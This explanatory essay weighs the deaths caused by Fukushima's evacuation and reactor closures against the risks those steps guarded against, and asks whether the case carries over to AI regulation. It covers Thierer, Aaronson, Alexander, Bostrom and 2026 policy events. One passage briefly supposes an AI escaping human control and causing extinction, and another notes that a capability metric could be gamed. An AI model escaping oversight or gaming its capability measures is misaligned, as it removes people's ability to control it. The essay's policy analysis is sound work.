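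The J-value result does not prove that the evacuation took more years of life than it saved, though critics sometimes read it that way. If 160,000 people had each gained the full three months, they would have gained 40,000 years in total. The 2,350 disaster-related deaths would have had to take an average of 17 years each to cancel that out. The true average gain was probably far below three months, since on Murakami and colleagues' figures a 40-year-old would have to avoid about 450 mSv to gain that much. But the J-value result is mainly about money, so even a relocation that killed nobody could fail the same test.

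Economists have also questioned the method itself. NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009) examined it for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which concluded from the review that the J-value was too simplistic to compete with established ways of valuing fatal risks. Those methods mostly rely on what people say or show they would pay for more safety, whereas the J-value infers this amount from income and life expectancy. Thomas and Jones (2011), in *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"*, defended the J-value as a source of objective advice. For Fukushima, averaging over a whole population also hides the larger benefit to small children.

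However, the finding that relocation was expensive for what it achieved does not depend on the J-value. The economist Oka calculated the cost per year of life saved for Japan's main radiation measures, including relocation, decontamination and food limits, and most exceeded 100 million yen, roughly a million dollars at the time. The long displacement is the hardest of the three precautions to defend given what officials knew when they chose it.

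### The reactor closures

Most of Japan's reactors shut down for routine inspections, and national and local authorities did not let them restart. No single order closed them all. By May 2012 none was running. Two operated for about a year from mid-2012, but no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, and passed much of that cost on to customers.

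*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because electricity became more expensive. It uses monthly data for 2007–2014 from 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. Prices rose more in some regions than others, partly because some had relied far more on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, which had little nuclear power to replace. These differences let the researchers separate the effect of price from changes that affected the whole country, such as energy-saving campaigns.

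Neidell and colleagues found that a 10% price increase cut household electricity use by about 3% two months later. Each hour below freezing raised monthly mortality by 0.028% compared with an hour of mild weather, and a 10% price increase added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect. At these rates, freezing temperatures would cause 1,683 deaths a year in the 21 cities, 320 of them due to higher prices. Over four years, higher prices would cause 1,280 deaths in those cities and more than 4,500 when scaled up to the whole country. The paper compares this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

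The direction of the effect is plausible, but the total depends heavily on Sapporo. This city in the far north has about 5% of the sample's population but 2,011 freezing hours a year, against an average of 173, so it accounts for around 60% of the sample's exposure to freezing weather. Households in that region are also more likely to heat with kerosene or gas, so electricity prices may affect them less. The researchers still find a price effect when they leave the region out of their regression, but they appear to have applied the same rate to Sapporo as to everywhere else when estimating the death toll. If electricity prices made no difference there, the total for the 21 cities would fall to about 500.

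The estimate could instead be too low. It uses an average price increase of 5.8% a year, and if that is the rise from one year to the next rather than the total rise since 2010, the estimate leaves out much of the increase. It also excludes deaths from air pollution from burning the extra fossil fuels.

The study does not estimate what the closures prevented. RTTNews' *Japan To Extend Nuke Plant Evacuation Zone To 30 Km* reports that in 2012 the nuclear regulator projected that severe accidents at four of 16 plants could cause contamination above an international evacuation benchmark more than 30 km away. Checking reactors before restarting them was therefore reasonable, though it is less clear that every plant had to stay shut for years. The government could have subsidised heating for poor and elderly households, which would have prevented some of the deaths whether or not the reactors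 restarted.

### What emergency planners changed

Japan's revised nuclear guidelines took effect in 2014. As Yasuda describes them, people within 5 km of a plant evacuate immediately in a severe accident, while those between 5 and 30 km generally begin by sheltering indoors. If the radiation there later exceeds 20 microsieverts an hour, the authorities relocate people temporarily.

Yasuda proposes a more individual rule for hospital patients. If the hospital still has power, staff and supplies, patients stay, and workers seal the building if radiation is high. If services have failed but radiation is low, the authorities bring in help. The hospital evacuates everyone only if services have failed and radiation is high, and medical staff plan the journey around each patient's condition. This rule requires some staff to remain in a contaminated area. International guidance sets no dose limit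 for informed volunteers doing life-saving work, provided the benefit outweighs the risk to them, but Yasuda accepts that some workers will refuse.

Matsumoto and colleagues note that the official criteria for evacuation still depend on measured radiation, with no standard for when a shortage of nurses or supplies should force a hospital to move. They want governments to set transport priorities, and hospitals to train for these decisions, before an accident.

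Sheltering also gives only limited protection. In modelling presented at the same symposium, two days indoors cut the first week's dose by only about 40% in accidents that release mainly radioactive gases, because radiation from the cloud comes through the roof. In the regulator's planning scenario, doses within 30 km would probably stay below 100 mSv, but Fukushima released roughly a hundred times as much caesium as in that scenario.

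Planners have made less progress on bringing people home sooner. Murakami suggests that residents and officials agree on standards before any accident, so they don't have to negotiate an acceptable dose while people wait in temporary housing.

Sites prepared to receive evacuees are the other weak point. When an earthquake hit the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, only one of the 22 shelters that the city of Wajima had designated for people needing care could operate. Older people who went to gymnasiums instead often lost strength and became disoriented, and care workers eventually set up a shelter for them in neighbouring Fukui Prefecture.

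## How is the case used in AI policy, and does the comparison hold?

Few people who argue about AI policy cite Fukushima's evacuation deaths directly; the deaths come up more often in arguments against precaution in general. People who compare AI with nuclear power are usually thinking instead of the harm from reactor closures after 2011, or from the decades of opposition that kept countries from building more plants.

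### What people take from the nuclear case

In a commentary, the American free-market group FEE puts the evacuation deaths at about 1,600 and draws the general lesson that "overreaction can be more costly than the original problem."

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, comes closest to using the case directly in an argument about AI. His 2019 essay on lives lost to precaution, which Human Progress reprinted, is about innovation in general. It mentions the evacuation deaths, but its main evidence is the estimate by Neidell and colleagues that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths from cold. Its other main example is Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. One of the crop's inventors thought regulation had delayed it by up to ten years. Thierer argues that a society learns to be safer by trying things and correcting its mistakes, so a rule against trying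 anything unproven leaves existing dangers in place.

Thierer is imprecise about the Fukushima evidence. He presents the 1,280 deaths as Japan's total, but they cover only 21 cities. He also says the government abandoned nuclear power entirely, although several reactors were running again by 2019.

In a follow-up on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer wrote that he did not oppose all preemptive regulation. He accepted outright bans where a risk is demonstrably highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. But he thought it "imprudent to ban the development of all new AI technologies" over a possible "Terminator scenario". Applied to an evacuation, the "highly probable" requirement would rule out moving people on a 10% chance of a huge release, even if moving them would save lives on average.

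Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, meaning that engineers never got the practice that would have made reactors cheaper and better. His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) repeats the point against proposals that developers must show a system is harmless before they release it. He allows that some uses, such as pervasive police facial recognition, may need precaution.

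The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a blunter version of the argument. In a 2023 manifesto, he claims that the precautionary principle was invented "to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ..." (quoted in Techdirt's *New Year's Message*, 2023). Most histories trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. He also says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*).

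In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson focuses on how sure the opponents of nuclear power were. He argues that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s, who thought they were saving the world, made reactors slow and expensive to build, which kept the world burning fossil fuels and helped bring about today's climate crisis. He takes this as a reason to distrust anyone's detailed forecast about AI, including optimistic ones, and doesn't conclude from it that AI is safe.

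Activists who were certain and wrong in one case are weak evidence about the next group. The people who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were also confident, and they were right. Aaronson himself would accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is a large risk, since a 2% chance of extinction for eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths. One of his readers replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI doom below 30%, in which case Aaronson should reject the bet by his own standard.

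The same history also supports an argument for more precaution. A March 2025 article in the online journal Just Security, also published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), warns that one large AI accident could turn the public against the technology. It cites an analysis that links the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The article recommends government testing of advanced models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and a plan for who does what in a crisis.

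The 72% figure may overstate the accident's effect, since American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s. But Fukushima fits the argument well, because better flood protection might have prevented the meltdowns, and with them the evacuation and the closures. Part of the resistance to nuclear power, which Thierer and Aaronson treat as the mistake, was a predictable reaction to accidents that earlier safety work could have prevented.

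### Is AI a different kind of bet?

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agrees that technology is usually "a great bet". His objection uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for what share of one's money to stake on each round of a favourable gamble to make the money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with probability p of winning, that share is 2p − 1.

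Suppose a gambler wins 60% of even-money bets, for which the Kelly share is 20%. Staking everything every time gives a higher average result, about six times the original money after ten rounds. But all of that average comes from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending up with 1,024 times the original money. In the other 99.4% of cases, the gambler has nothing left. Alexander argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world "is betting 100%," whereas when a new fuel or medicine goes badly, humanity loses part of its stake and can try again.

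One reader answered that refusing the technology is the all-or-nothing bet, because developers can pursue it gradually and study the dangers as they go. Another pointed out that Kelly's formula favours a series of small bets, which for AI would mean building a little, seeing how it goes, and then building more. Alexander doesn't think refusal is safe either. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes him as saying there is a more than 50% chance that, without AI, "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

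The case for small bets depends on whether people could survive the first serious failure and learn from it. Nuclear power met that condition, because regulators could still change the rules after the disasters at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that there would be a second chance.

Taken literally, the Kelly criterion forbids any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and whatever the prize. Humanity runs some risk of extinction with or without AI, so the rule would forbid both choices. Choosing between them requires comparing the probability of extinction in each case.

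### How far does the comparison hold?

The argument from Fukushima to AI policy has roughly this form:

1. At Fukushima, precaution killed more people than the radiation would have.
2. Strict AI regulation resembles that precaution in the ways that made it so costly.
3. So strict AI regulation would probably kill more people than it saved.

The claim about Fukushima is well supported for some care homes and probably true of the evacuation as a whole, at least when measured in deaths. It is unsettled for the reactor closures because Neidell and colleagues did not estimate what harm the closures prevented. Most of the difficulty is in showing that AI policy resembles the Fukushima case.

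Radiation is one of the best-understood hazards. Officials can measure it with a meter, and researchers can turn a dose into an expected number of cancers. In March 2011, officials did not know how much more radiation the reactors would release. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no unit like the millisievert, and there is no past case to calibrate one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models when to launch AI far more capable than people. When he adds safety tests to the model, he starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and treats them as equally likely. Nobody can yet do for AI what Murakami and colleagues did for the care homes, which is as much a problem for people who call AI regulation excessive as for people who call it necessary. The comparison works better for fraud or hacking, where investigators can count the victims.

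The worst cases also differ in size. Even Kondo's deliberately extreme scenario for the Japanese government went no further than helping people leave areas as far away as Tokyo. If an AI escaped human control, there might be nowhere to evacuate to. A commenter on *Responsible nuclear power*, a forum post parodying AI companies' safety policies, thinks regulators have harmfully over-regulated nuclear power and wants AI policy to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. "The problem is just that the costs might be extremely high," the commenter adds, and might include human extinction. So someone can fully agree with Thierer and Aaronson about reactors and still want strict rules for AI.

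Moving frail patients injured them directly. Most AI regulation would do harm by delaying something useful, such as a new drug, so the reactor closures are the closer parallel. People die when a cure is delayed, but counting those deaths requires assuming that the AI would have found the cure, that the rule delayed it, and that researchers had no other way to find it. Bostrom, who mostly favours speed, doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach patients worldwide. Regulation could also injure people directly. A hospital that lost an AI system overnight, with no tested replacement, would be in a similar position to the Minamisoma care homes.

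Old people suffered most of the harm from the Fukushima evacuation, while small children had the most to gain from it. Bostrom finds a similar split over delaying superintelligence. Old and sick people have the most to lose because they may die before it arrives, while the young can wait for safer systems. The cases differ in that the people who left Fukushima were mostly those the radiation threatened, whereas a few companies and governments can impose the risk of advanced AI on everyone else.

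Governments can reverse a precaution, but often slowly. Some of Fukushima's evacuees were still away 15 years later. Bostrom worries that a temporary AI pause could become a permanent ban. He also worries that computing hardware would keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt once it ended. Others fear that enforcing a global ban would require a tyranny. AI Impacts thinks regulation would more likely hold back only AI and leave the rest of life much as it was, and nuclear power since the 1970s is a fair precedent. Holding back AI would still be a great loss if AI could have cured major diseases, but people could change their minds later, which they could not do after an extinction.

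AI companies and governments have had years of warning about a possible catastrophe, so they have more time to prepare than Fukushima's officials had once the reactors began to fail. But they may have little time to respond once something goes wrong. Another of Alexander's readers thought the two technologies differ mainly in speed and visibility, because anyone can watch a reactor being built over several years, while a company can deploy new software before outsiders understand it. The planning failures at Fukushima are therefore probably more useful to AI policy than the death toll. AI companies could prepare fallback systems before anyone orders a shutdown, a kind of preparation that Japan's hospitals lacked.

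### How much would a precaution have to achieve?

Suppose that a precaution causes one million deaths and that the catastrophe it guards against would kill eight billion people. The precaution would save as many lives as it takes, on average, if it cut the probability of the catastrophe by 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average, eight times the number the precaution takes.

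To be worthwhile, the precaution must lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 8,000 in absolute terms. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, even eliminating it would save only 800,000 lives on average, which is not enough to justify the precaution. The illustration therefore still depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and expert estimates of that differ by several orders of magnitude.

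A larger difficulty is that the precaution may not reduce the risk at all. Thierer expects that many countries would never agree to a pause. Bostrom lists ways a pause could make matters worse, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes or towards less scrupulous developers. If a rule raises the probability of catastrophe even slightly, it does that harm in addition to delaying the benefits.

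The arithmetic can also justify almost any precaution. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk is worth eight lives, and nobody can tell a real reduction of that size from an imaginary one. One of Alexander's readers asked whether physicists should have shut down their particle colliders in case the machines destroyed the universe. Counting future generations makes the problem worse because it greatly increases the number of lives at stake. A sensible limit is to ask for some evidence of how the catastrophe could happen and how the precaution would make it less likely. It is also only fair to give equal weight to remote harms from the precaution, such as a future plague that only advanced AI could have stopped.

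### What would a delay cost?

Bostrom's paper is the most direct attempt to quantify the harm of waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could bring death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

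This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only lengthened people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice most supporters of a pause have in mind.

When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, waiting becomes more attractive if safety research lowers the risk fast enough. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers study the finished system. Safety tests work better than any fixed delay, because developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails.

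Bostrom's results are probably biased towards haste because his model uses too high a death rate. To give people an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. The real figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.8%. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, or 1 in 130. At Bostrom's death rate, the reduction would have to be up to three times as large.

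In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. The forum version opens with a warning that the analysis omits other important factors, including the risk to humanity's long-term future. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Two precautions from 2026

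On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

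Like the evacuation, the withdrawal was abrupt, and anyone who depended on the two models had to find a substitute at once. But it lasted 19 days and other models remained available, so it probably did little lasting harm. A precaution that does so little harm could be worthwhile even against a fairly unlikely danger. The stronger objection is to how the government did it, because companies and their customers learn little from a sudden order about what to prepare for. A government that may need to withdraw a model can publish beforehand what would trigger the order and what evidence would end it. It can also give hospitals and other critical users time to switch, unless the danger is immediate.

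On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, but only at set points. It would also use time to prepare that Fukushima's officials didn't have. As in Bostrom's model with safety tests, the length of any delay would depend on what developers can show.

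Whether such limits would reduce the risk depends partly on whether every leading developer accepted them and partly on the measure used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Japan had a similar problem when many people mistook its rough decontamination standard for a safety limit. A limit on perplexity could likewise hold back a harmless model while allowing a more dangerous one.
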